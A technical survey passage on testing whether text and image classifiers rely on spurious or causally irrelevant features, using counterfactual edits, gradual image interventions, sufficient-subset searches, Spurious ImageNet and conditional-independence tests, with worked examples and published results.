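Text is easy to edit when the feature is separate from the rest of the input. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether a person with a given attribute would believe a claim. They swapped the attribute, for instance "rural" for "urban", kept the claim the same, and counted how many predictions flipped. They repeated the count on claims that the two groups had judged the same way, where the attribute carries no information about the answer.

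Most features of text are harder to separate from the sentence around them. *UNMASK* automates both the search for such features and the editing. Its main test used BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the sentence pairs of MNLI, whose labels are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". This produced 625 candidates.
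2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. After the program had also merged near-duplicates, 172 patterns were left.
3. A statistical filter keeps patterns that go with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the association must be significant after a correction for the number of tests. It must then hold up on a separate 30% of the data. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
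4. Each pattern then goes through the screening test described earlier, on examples whose correct label contradicts it. All ten passed on both classifiers.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the label. The Python test confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts.
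6. For each accepted pair, the program calculates the shift in the probability of the associated label $y_k$:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{edit}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j)$$

A pattern counts as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The paired test compares each text with its own changed version, so differences between texts do not affect the result.

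Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
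| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
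| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts must be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three patterns verified only on BERT.

Several of these patterns involve negation, which is relevant to whether sentences contradict each other, but the edits change the wording and keep the meaning. In one example, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second denies it because "no one knows this construction style". The edited second sentence says that temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The two sentences still contradict each other, so if the probability of "contradiction" falls, the classifier was relying on particular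 words rather than on the denial itself.

The bottom row, which has the highest odds ratio, is weak evidence for *UNMASK*'s claim that a strong correlation in the data need not carry over to the classifier. The average fall of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the one for negation words, which passed, but it comes from 27 pairs instead of 421. According to the paper's power calculation, a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time, so "not verified" here means that the result is inconclusive.

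None of the patterns passed in sentiment classification. The search found ten patterns for each of two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. All were sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and the average shifts were 0.26 and 0.67 points. Since the edits had to preserve the sentiment, they replaced one way of expressing praise or complaint with another. The result therefore suggests that BERT did not depend on the exact words, but not that it ignored sentiment, and it comes from a single training run.

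### Limiting the shifts to confident inputs

*UNMASK* averages over all accepted pairs and does not report a separate figure for confident predictions. Computing that figure from the same pairs would take little extra work. One would keep only the pairs whose original text meets the confidence threshold, measure the change for the class the classifier predicted on that text rather than for the pattern's associated label, and average the absolute changes.

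The confidence threshold applies only to the original text. If the edited text also had to meet it, the average would leave out the pairs in which the edit lowered confidence below the threshold.

The restricted figure could differ greatly from the published one. Suppose 80% of the pairs are confident. An average fall of 8 points could mean that every confident prediction falls by 10 points and the others do not change, which makes confident reliance 0.10. It could also mean that the confident predictions do not change and the other 20% fall by 40 points each, which makes confident reliance zero.

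The existing pairs also have two drawbacks for this purpose. They come from the training data, on which a classifier is often more confident than on new text. They also come only from examples that have both the pattern and its associated label. This excludes texts that have the pattern but a different label, where confident errors would occur. It would be better to edit a larger set of new texts that covers every label, because a strict threshold could leave too few pairs for the rarer patterns.

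### Text from a known causal model

A language model that rewrites a sentence can change more than it was asked to, and nobody has the true counterfactual text to compare it with. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating the original text from a causal model that the researchers wrote. In one of its three datasets, the causal model specifies how job applicants' attributes, such as gender, age, education and work experience, influence one another, with random noise added to each. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting values, a persona (motivations, skills and so on) and a template taken from a real statement. The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence and forum posts about symptoms.

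To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues hold the noise, persona and template fixed, set one attribute to a new value, and recalculate everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with random sampling turned off, because sampling could add chance differences between the two versions.

This procedure does not hold everything else fixed. Changing a job applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because gender influences both in the causal model. The change in output therefore reflects the total effect of gender, including its effect through other attributes, and a classifier that looked only at work experience could still respond. Toker and colleagues measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all classes. Sensitivity to gender was 0.361 in a version of Qwen-2.5 trained on the data and 0.208 in GPT-4o,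 while the effect of gender on the true label was 0.369. The figure for Qwen-2.5 is close to what a perfect classifier would show, so it is not evidence of reliance on an irrelevant feature. Isolating the direct effect would require keeping the other attributes at their old values and having GPT-4o write the text again.

The known counterfactuals can also be used to test ordinary edits, in which a language model rewrites a finished text to reflect a change in one attribute. In the version that worked best, the prompt told the model to keep confounders fixed (attributes that influence both the changed attribute and the outcome) but let it alter attributes through which the change takes effect. Even these edits estimated the effects poorly. Their average error was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the best method that looked for a similar existing text with the other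 value of the attribute. They ranked pairs of changes by size correctly only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Language models had done better than such matching methods on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the reference edits. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a text, which is different from following the process that produced it.

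The poor result shows that an edit can read well and still give the wrong effect. It does not apply directly to edits that change only an irrelevant feature, because the reference effects include changes in other attributes. All the texts are also synthetic.

### Changing an image by degrees

A background or a fur colour can change a little or a lot, and a single swap tests only one amount. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, instead produce a whole series of edits. They use an image-editing model that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". The model works by removing noise from an image in many steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction ($e_{\text{text}}$) and once without it ($e_{\text{none}}$), and combines the two:

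$$\bar{e} = e_{\text{none}} + s\,(e_{\text{text}} - e_{\text{none}})$$

Raising the scale $s$ makes the model follow the instruction more strongly. As they raised it from about 1 to 13, a light-furred dog gradually turned dark. They ran the classifier on every version and plotted the output against the scale. To sum up the curve, they average the size of its slope over the $N$ versions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_x f|\big] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} |\nabla_x f(I_x)|$$

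A value of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. With only two versions, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, as the paper's 2025 version shows. Confident reliance averages this difference. Because noise can also produce steep slopes, the paper's test shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times to check whether the real order gives an unusual score.

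If the output only moves in one direction, the average slope is roughly the total change divided by the number of steps, so it adds little to a swap between the two ends. It adds more when the output moves away from its starting value and then comes back. Penzel and Denzler imagine applying an age classifier to images of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age might rise as the hair turns grey and fall again as it turns white, since some young people bleach their hair. Swapping brown for white would then show no effect.

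They found a similar pattern with real photographs. They put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and measured how well the vision-language model CLIP matched each picture to descriptions of the animal. The match was best from the side and worst from the front and the back. Comparing only the front with the back would have shown little of CLIP's dependence on orientation.

The curve also shows where a prediction changes. Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set all the cats were dark and all the dogs light, and in another the colours were reversed. In the third, fur colour was not tied to the label. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, the network trained on dark cats changed its answer from "dog" to "cat", and the one trained on dark dogs changed from "cat" to "dog". The unbiased network answered "dog" throughout. The average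 slopes were almost the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, because the unbiased network's output also moved towards "cat" but did not cross the decision boundary. Over all test images of dark cats, the scores separated the biased networks from the unbiased one more clearly, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015.

In a public archive of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless". Penzel and Denzler tested for this with a simpler edit, blending patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, at opacities from fully transparent to fully opaque. For one type of network, the average slope was 0.00531 after training on data with patches and 0.00061 after training without them. On average, the network trained with patches changed its answer from melanoma to harmless as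 the patch became visible.

To measure confident reliance, one could draw such a curve for every confident input and record the weakest edit that lowers confidence in the original class below the threshold $\tau$. This would give the share of confident predictions lost at each edit strength. Penzel and Denzler did not select images by confidence. The same edit value can also change one picture much more than another. In the 2025 version, predictions for different animals flipped at different values, so averaging the curves turned several sudden drops into one gentle slope. The measured darkness of the fur would be a better horizontal axis.

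### How edits fail

**The edit may change the correct label.** A good classifier should then change its answer, but this would be wrongly counted as reliance on the irrelevant feature. When a person checked 100 of the edits that *UNMASK* had accepted, 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. In some of the failures, the edit had softened "never" to "rarely", which made a contradiction less clear. Under a more lenient reading, all 50 MNLI edits kept the label.

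Even a few edits that change the correct label can produce a large average shift. If 10% of edits change the label, and a perfect classifier's probability falls from 1 to 0 on each, the average fall is 10 points, which is larger than half of the shifts in the table above. This is the worst case, and it cannot explain the shift for at least one pattern. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits, and when these removed "no" or "none" from sentences paired with "there" or "is", RoBERTa's probabilities hardly moved on average, although they should have moved if many labels had changed.

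People reveal the problem when they label the edited inputs without seeing the originals. If a few shifts are very large and many are small, the pairs with the large shifts are also worth reading individually.

An edit can change a second feature along with the intended one. *iFlip* (2026) uses repeated edits to flip labels. In one example, four rounds of feedback lengthened the sentence "A man making designs in the dirt outside" from 8 words to 46. The aim was to make the classifier predict "contradiction", but it predicted "neutral", which is associated with long second sentences in MNLI. Nobody can tell from this pair whether the classifier responded to the content or the length.

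Some features are almost impossible to change alone. An editor usually has to rewrite most of one sentence to leave it with at most two words in common with another, and this pattern had the largest shift in the table. *UNMASK* also removes several patterns at once if they occur in the same text, so a shift can include the effects of the others. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed on BERT when removed together, but interjections did not pass when removed alone.

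Editing an image can also change features that were meant to stay fixed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes that text instructions often cause heavy changes to the background or to unrelated attributes. When Penzel and Denzler asked for a darker or brighter background with the fur unchanged, one edit altered the animal more than the background and another replaced the animal. They switched to darkening or brightening the edges of the picture with a fixed formula. At the strongest settings, even the unbiased network classified some dogs as cats, perhaps because the change had extended to the animal.

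Measuring both the original and edited versions can catch many of these failures. For text, this means comparing their lengths and running the tests for all the other patterns on both. For a background edit, the pixels inside the animal's outline should be identical before and after. These checks can still miss a change in a feature that nobody thought to measure.

The edit leaves traces of the generator. A generated image may be slightly blurred, and a rewritten sentence may have the style of the language model that wrote it. The classifier may respond to these traces instead of the feature. This is a likely reason Goyal and colleagues got such low estimates when they compared original bars with generated ones. The same thing happened with photographs of bathrooms and showers that they had pasted objects into. With the strongest correlation, the true effect was 0.69. Comparing two generated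 images gave an estimate of 0.65, while comparing an original with a generated one gave 0.35.

Traces lowered the estimate in those tests, but they could raise confident reliance. A prediction with a confidence of 0.99 can hardly go higher, so nearly any disturbance lowers it, and absolute changes cannot cancel out. One can check for traces by passing an input through the generator without changing the feature. If the classifier's output changes, the generator is responsible for at least part of the effect. Comparing against this regenerated version instead of the original removes much of the problem, and one can still select inputs by the classifier's confidence in the original.

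**Some inputs have no valid edit.** Goyal and colleagues note that their definition assumes one can change a concept and leave all others alone, which fails if two concepts exclude each other. An automatic editor may also run out of attempts before it produces a valid edit. The average then covers only the inputs that were easy to edit, and the classifier may behave differently on the rest.

An evaluator can detect this failure only by counting the inputs that have no valid edit. Since each change lies between 0 and 1, this count also bounds the error in the average. If 80% of the confident inputs have a valid edit and their average change is 0.10, confident reliance over all confident inputs is between 0.08 and 0.28. The lower bound assumes a change of 0 for each of the other 20%, and the upper bound assumes a change of 1.

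## Testing whether irrelevant features alone produce a confident prediction

This test removes the bird from an image and keeps the background, the reverse of a counterfactual edit, which changes only the background. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a duck on a lake "waterbird" with 0.97 confidence. If the confidence is still 0.96 after someone paints over the duck, the lake alone is enough for a confident prediction.

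In the notation used for confident reliance, let $r_0$ be a blank version of everything that bears on the label. The share of confident predictions that survive the removal is

$$P\big(f_{\hat{y}}(s, r_0) \ge \tau \;\big|\; f_{\hat{y}}(s, r) \ge \tau\big)$$

A lake can be enough to make a classifier predict "waterbird" even though its probability of sufficiency for the label is zero. The test is informative only if the classifier's confidence on a completely blank input stays below the threshold. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, so a classifier given a blank input might reasonably answer "landbird" with a confidence of 0.77. With a threshold of 0.75, the test would count that default answer as an effect of the background.

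### Removing words until the answer changes

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of the test for text, called input reduction. The method repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the network's confidence, for as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, a network had to read a paragraph and answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After the deletions left only the word "did" in the question, the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

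The procedure shortened questions about paragraphs to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentences of SNLI pairs to 1.5. Crowd workers scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions about paragraphs and 32 on the shortened ones. The network's accuracy could not fall, because the procedure never accepts a deletion that changes the network's answer. The network also still had the whole paragraph, so the word "did" was not its only evidence.

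Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a network to give low confidence on fragments. They continued training the networks with an extra term that rewarded evenly spread probabilities on the fragments. After this training, questions about paragraphs shrank only to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on the full questions did not fall.

In a superficially similar experiment on language models, Juston, Karim and colleagues (*Prompt Minimization*, 2026) cut long prompts for two open models to between 4% and 25% of their length, on average, and got answers with much the same meaning. But their programs rewrote the prompts to preserve their meaning, so the result shows that the prompts were wordy, not that the models are confident about meaningless fragments.

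### Searching for a sufficient subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned the idea into a general algorithm. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the confidence at or above $\tau$ when everything else is masked. For an image, the search works as follows:

1. Start with an image whose confidence is at least $\tau$.
2. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with its average value over the dataset. Permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the confidence in the predicted class least.
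3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$ again. The restored pixels are the subset.
5. To find further subsets, mask this one in the original image and start again. Stop when the remaining pixels no longer reach $\tau$.

The third step continues after the confidence falls below $\tau$, because the confidence can rise again as more pixels are masked. The subset is always sufficient, and masking any one of its pixels would make it insufficient. A smaller sufficient subset may still exist among the combinations the search didn't try.

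The search is slow because finding one subset takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 4 billion for one of 299 by 299. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a faster version. In each round, the program computes a gradient to estimate, for all pixels at once, how masking each one would change the confidence. It then masks the 100 pixels whose masking should leave the confidence highest, so the larger image takes about 900 rounds. Because the program still runs the classifier on the final subset, the classifier's confidence on that subset is certain to reach $\tau$, but the subset may be larger than the one from the slow search.

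Other researchers define sufficiency differently. For example, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) counts part of an image as sufficient if the classifier keeps 90% of its original score when the rest of the image is blurred.

Under that rule, a prediction with an original confidence of 0.5 has to reach only 0.45, which is too low to count as confident. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, require only that the predicted class stay the same, whatever its score. A fixed threshold is better for studying confident predictions.

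### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues applied the slow search to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, the average subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels. Poor calibration explains only part of why the subsets were so small. According to the supplement to *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, temperature scaling to improve calibration raised the average to 2.9% and 3.5% for two of the networks. After scaling, the third network reached 0.99 confidence on only 23 of the 10,000 test images, and its average subset covered 8.3% of the image.

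For further tests, they kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the search in every image, and compared them with a random 5%. They also trained new networks on such subsets alone. The table gives accuracy on test images:

| Network | Original, full images | Original, searched 5% | Original, random 5% | New, searched 5% | New, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
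| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people classified a sample of the searched subsets with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their accuracy was 68.2% when they could see half of the pixels.

The comparison with people favors the network, because the search picks pixels that suit that particular network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified the first network's pixel subsets with only 25.8% accuracy, much closer to the people's score than to the first network's 94.8%.

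On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed a subset averaging 9.1% of the image to reach a confidence of 0.9. These subsets clustered along the borders, although the objects are usually near the middle. For a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that are meaningless to people. It overlaps with reliance on causally irrelevant features but is not the same, because the meaningless parts can belong to the object itself. Twenty-five scattered pixels from a ship's hull are part of the ship, even if nobody could recognise it from them, whereas the sky behind a traffic light is irrelevant to the label. To test irrelevant features specifically, an evaluator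 should mask the whole object first and search only among the pixels outside it.

### Subset size, errors and two remedies

On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, but this cannot explain the difference. Lower confidence should have made the subsets larger, because fewer pixels can be removed before the confidence drops below the threshold. Carter and colleagues infer that errors often come from smaller and more spurious patterns. This is plausible, since a picture of a cat contains little that resembles a dog, and a confident wrong answer may have to come from a small part of it. But they did not test the cause directly.

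Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in 15 ImageNet models. After allowing for differences between models, the subsets of misclassified images were larger by 2.6% of the image's area. Their test includes unconfident predictions, so it does not refute the earlier result for confident ones.

In their study, EVA-Giant, a model with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average to keep its predicted class, and Inception v3 needed 23.9%. Carter and colleagues found less than half that, 9.1%, for a network of the same design as Inception v3, even though they required a confidence of 0.9, which is usually harder than keeping the predicted class. The two studies used different images and searches, so subset sizes are comparable only within a study. Each size is also an upper limit on the smallest sufficient subset.

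Carter and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Ensembling.** Averaging five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and made the subsets larger.
- **Input dropout.** Blanking a random 20% of the pixels, in training and in testing, also made the subsets larger. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

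Larger subsets are not necessarily more meaningful. A subset that produces a confident prediction in one network rarely does so in another, so an ensemble's subset may simply combine several meaningless ones. Input dropout may enlarge subsets by breaking up spurious patterns, as Carter and colleagues suggest, or by making networks less erratic on images with missing pixels.

### What the choice of pixels gives away

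The new networks in the table were trained on masked images, and they classify the searched subsets about as well as the original networks classify full images. This addresses an objection to all these results, that the original networks' confidence on masked images may be an accident because such images look nothing like their training data. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that hold in both the training and the test images.

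However, the positions of the chosen pixels can themselves reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the object is blanked out, the position of the hole still shows which side it was on. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the positions of pixels picked out by saliency maps. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

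*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a program that learns which features to select can reveal the label by selecting a single feature, for instance by always showing the first pixel for cats and the second for dogs. Carter and colleagues' search chooses pixels according to the class that the original network predicted, in both training and test images, though it doesn't learn such a code. A new network could therefore score well partly by inferring the original network's prediction from the pixels' positions.

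Random subsets do not have this problem, and their results are more modest. On CIFAR-10, new networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy on a random 5% of pixels. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4% on searched subsets of 10% of pixels, but another reached 64.5% on random subsets of the same size, so the search added only about 7 points. Ten percent of the pixels, scattered evenly, still give a coarse picture of the whole object.

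Retraining also produces a different classifier. The new ResNet20 scored 92.5% on searched subsets but only 21.0% on full images, so it may use quite different features from the original. The check can show that the subsets contain information about the class, but not that the original network uses that information when given the whole image.

A better control is to use the same mask for every image, such as one that hides everything except the border, because its shape then gives no information about the image. Another is to make the mask hard to detect, as Rong and colleagues do by filling each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) adds an artificial cue to an image, then removes it by restoring the original pixels instead of blanking the area.

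### Real inputs without the relevant part

Evaluators can avoid masks by finding real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For example, networks label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present. They still predict "hummingbird" when the photograph shows bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the available labels.

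To find such features, they split a network's score for each class into components and had a person look at the images that activated the ten most promising components. They found 322 features in 233 classes. For each of 100 of these features, they selected 75 photographs from a separate public collection to form a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of four networks predicted the associated class.

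They score a classifier by how well its probability for a class separates these photographs from real examples of the class. The score, an AUROC averaged over the 100 classes, depends heavily on pre-training, especially on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes:

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
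| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

A likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A network that has to distinguish flags from flagpoles can't treat a flag as proof of a flagpole. But after this pre-training, the final ImageNet classifiers still did badly on some classes, including flagpoles and bookshops. Pre-training on larger collections did not help more. EVA-Giant scored 0.919, and a version of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned images scored 0.912.

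The score has two limitations as a measure of confident predictions. The photographs had to fool at least two networks, so the score does not measure how often an ordinary bird feeder leads to an error. It also depends only on the ranking of the probabilities. If a network gave "hummingbird" a probability of 0.95 for every feeder and 0.99 for every hummingbird, it would score a perfect 1 while confidently mislabelling every feeder. Reporting the share of photographs for which the probability of the wrong class reaches $\tau$ would be more informative.

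*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tests text models by replacing part of the input instead of deleting it. The test takes a sentence pair that a model has labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaces the first sentence with one from another pair chosen at random. The two sentences are now unrelated, so the model's label should become "neutral". If it does not, the second sentence was enough to produce the original label. In a check of 50 such pairs from MNLI, the correct label had changed in every one. GPT-3 became less responsive to the swap when its prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy on ordinary test data improved.

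### Sufficiency and reliance

A background can be enough for a confident prediction without affecting it when the bird is present. The reverse can also happen. Two functions in *What made you do this?* make this clear, one that returns the largest of several scores and one that returns the smallest. Suppose a classifier computes one score for the bird and one for the background. Each is 0.97 if that part suggests a waterbird, 0.03 if it suggests a landbird, and 0.5 if it is blank. For a duck on a lake, the probability of "waterbird" is then:

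| The classifier returns | Original | Duck removed | Lake changed to forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger score | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The smaller score | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| The background score | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The bird score | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the lake is sufficient, but changing it has no effect. This classifier is still dangerous, because it would label a sparrow over water "waterbird" with the same confidence. Someone who only changed the backgrounds behind ducks would miss the problem. In the second row, the lake is not sufficient, yet changing it reverses the prediction.

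The answer can also depend on the threshold. In the earlier example with two features, the background alone justifies a probability of 0.95, so it is sufficient at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.99. Switching the background, however, flips every confident prediction at either threshold.

Some researchers look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary for a classifier's prediction. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls such a set complete, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same definition for medical images.

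In sentence-pair tasks, a model trained only on the second sentence can often guess the label, but models trained on both sentences can still use the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on pairs whose label a model trained only on the second sentence had guessed correctly. When the researchers edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed, models trained on both sentences were able to predict the new label. This is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that such models ignore the first sentence. Elazar and colleagues tested more tasks and models and found that whether models ignore part of the input varies with the dataset.

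A negative result does not rule out trivial patterns in a dataset. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some of these patterns can appear only when both parts of the input are present. A model given only one part cannot find them, just as removing the duck does not expose the classifier in the second row of the table.

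## Estimating reliance when the feature cannot be edited

Some features cannot be edited without changing others. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. Making an irregular lesion symmetric would require redrawing much of the picture, which would also alter the lesion's area, colour and border. Similarly, nobody can change the age of a person whose walk a phone has recorded, or the hospital where a brain scan was taken. But evaluators often know the value of such a feature for every example, so they can check whether the classifier's output varies with it.

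### Comparing examples that share a label

A plain correlation between a feature and the output is a poor guide to whether the classifier uses the feature. Reimers and colleagues trained a tiny network to distinguish noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. Seven small pixel patterns appear in every box and in no cross, and the network was only large enough to detect one of them. Even so, each pattern's presence explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output, because every picture of a box contains all seven. Reimers and colleagues then looked only at variation among pictures with the same label, where noise makes each pattern slightly clearer in some pictures than in others. The pattern the network used was still strongly related to the output (p < 0.001), but there was no evidence of a relationship for the other six (p between 0.38 and 0.98).

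Counts show why this works. As in the earlier example with two features, suppose the bird's shape matches the label 90% of the time and the background matches it 95% of the time. One classifier follows the shape and another follows the background. The last two columns give the number of photographs that each one labels "waterbird":

| Bird | Background | Photographs | Shape classifier | Background classifier |
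|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 950 | 855 (90%) | 950 (100%) |
| Waterbird | Land | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| Landbird | Water | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 (100%) |
| Landbird | Land | 950 | 95 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

The shape classifier does not use the background, but across all photographs it predicts "waterbird" for 86% of those with water backgrounds and 14% of those with land backgrounds, a gap of 72 points. The gap disappears when the comparison is limited to birds with the same label. The background classifier's gap is 100 points in both comparisons.

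Conditional mutual information summarises such a table in one number. With $Y$ for the label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $S$ for the irrelevant feature, it is

$$I(\hat{Y}; S \mid Y) = \sum_{y,\, \hat{y},\, s} P(y, \hat{y}, s)\, \log_2 \frac{P(\hat{y}, s \mid y)}{P(\hat{y} \mid y)\, P(s \mid y)}$$

It is zero when the prediction and the feature are independent within every label. It is 0 bits for the shape classifier and 0.29 bits for the background classifier. If half the birds of each kind were over water, it would be 1 bit for the background classifier, even though the classifier would be the same. Its size depends on how much the feature varies among examples with the same label, so it does not measure reliance.

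Comparing examples with the same label suits this example because the background is an effect of the label, but under some causal graphs the comparison should be among all examples.

### What such tests have found

In a small dataset, gaps also arise by chance. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) offers a test that accounts for this. The test repeatedly shuffles the feature's values among the examples while preserving the feature's relationship with the label. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the feature is at least as strongly associated with the output as in the real data. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a feature that explained about 4% of the variance in the output.

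Spisak applied the test to a classifier that diagnoses autism from brain scans, using data from 866 people at several centres. Within each diagnosis, the output depended on the centre and on how much people moved in the scanner (both p < 0.0001). The centre explained 1.9% of the variation in the diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the output. If the output were related to the centre only through the diagnosis, we would expect the second figure to be smaller than the first. The test still detected a dependence (p = 0.009) after ComBat, a standard correction for differences between centres.

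A companion test checks whether the feature could explain all of the classifier's performance. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of brain scans from the UK Biobank, uses both tests. A low p-value in the first test is evidence that the output depends on the feature, while a low p-value in the second is evidence that the classifier also uses something else.

Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, examined a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from a phone's motion sensor. Older people walk more slowly and are also more likely to have the disease, so the classifier can gain accuracy by detecting age. In data from 3,944 people, its output depended on age among people with the same diagnosis. A common remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts each sensor feature from age, subtract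 it from the feature, and train the classifier on the remainder. This raised accuracy, but only because it made age easier to detect. One of the features took only two values, and subtracting a sloping line from it produced numbers that varied with age. The tests on the classifier's output revealed this problem, but a check for linear correlation would have missed it because those numbers had zero linear correlation with age.

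They also selected people so that those with and without the disease had similar ages. The classifier's output still depended on age within each diagnosis. Chaibub Neto and colleagues count this classifier as unconfounded because age no longer helps to predict the disease in the matched data. But the remaining dependence on age is what a measure of reliance is meant to capture.

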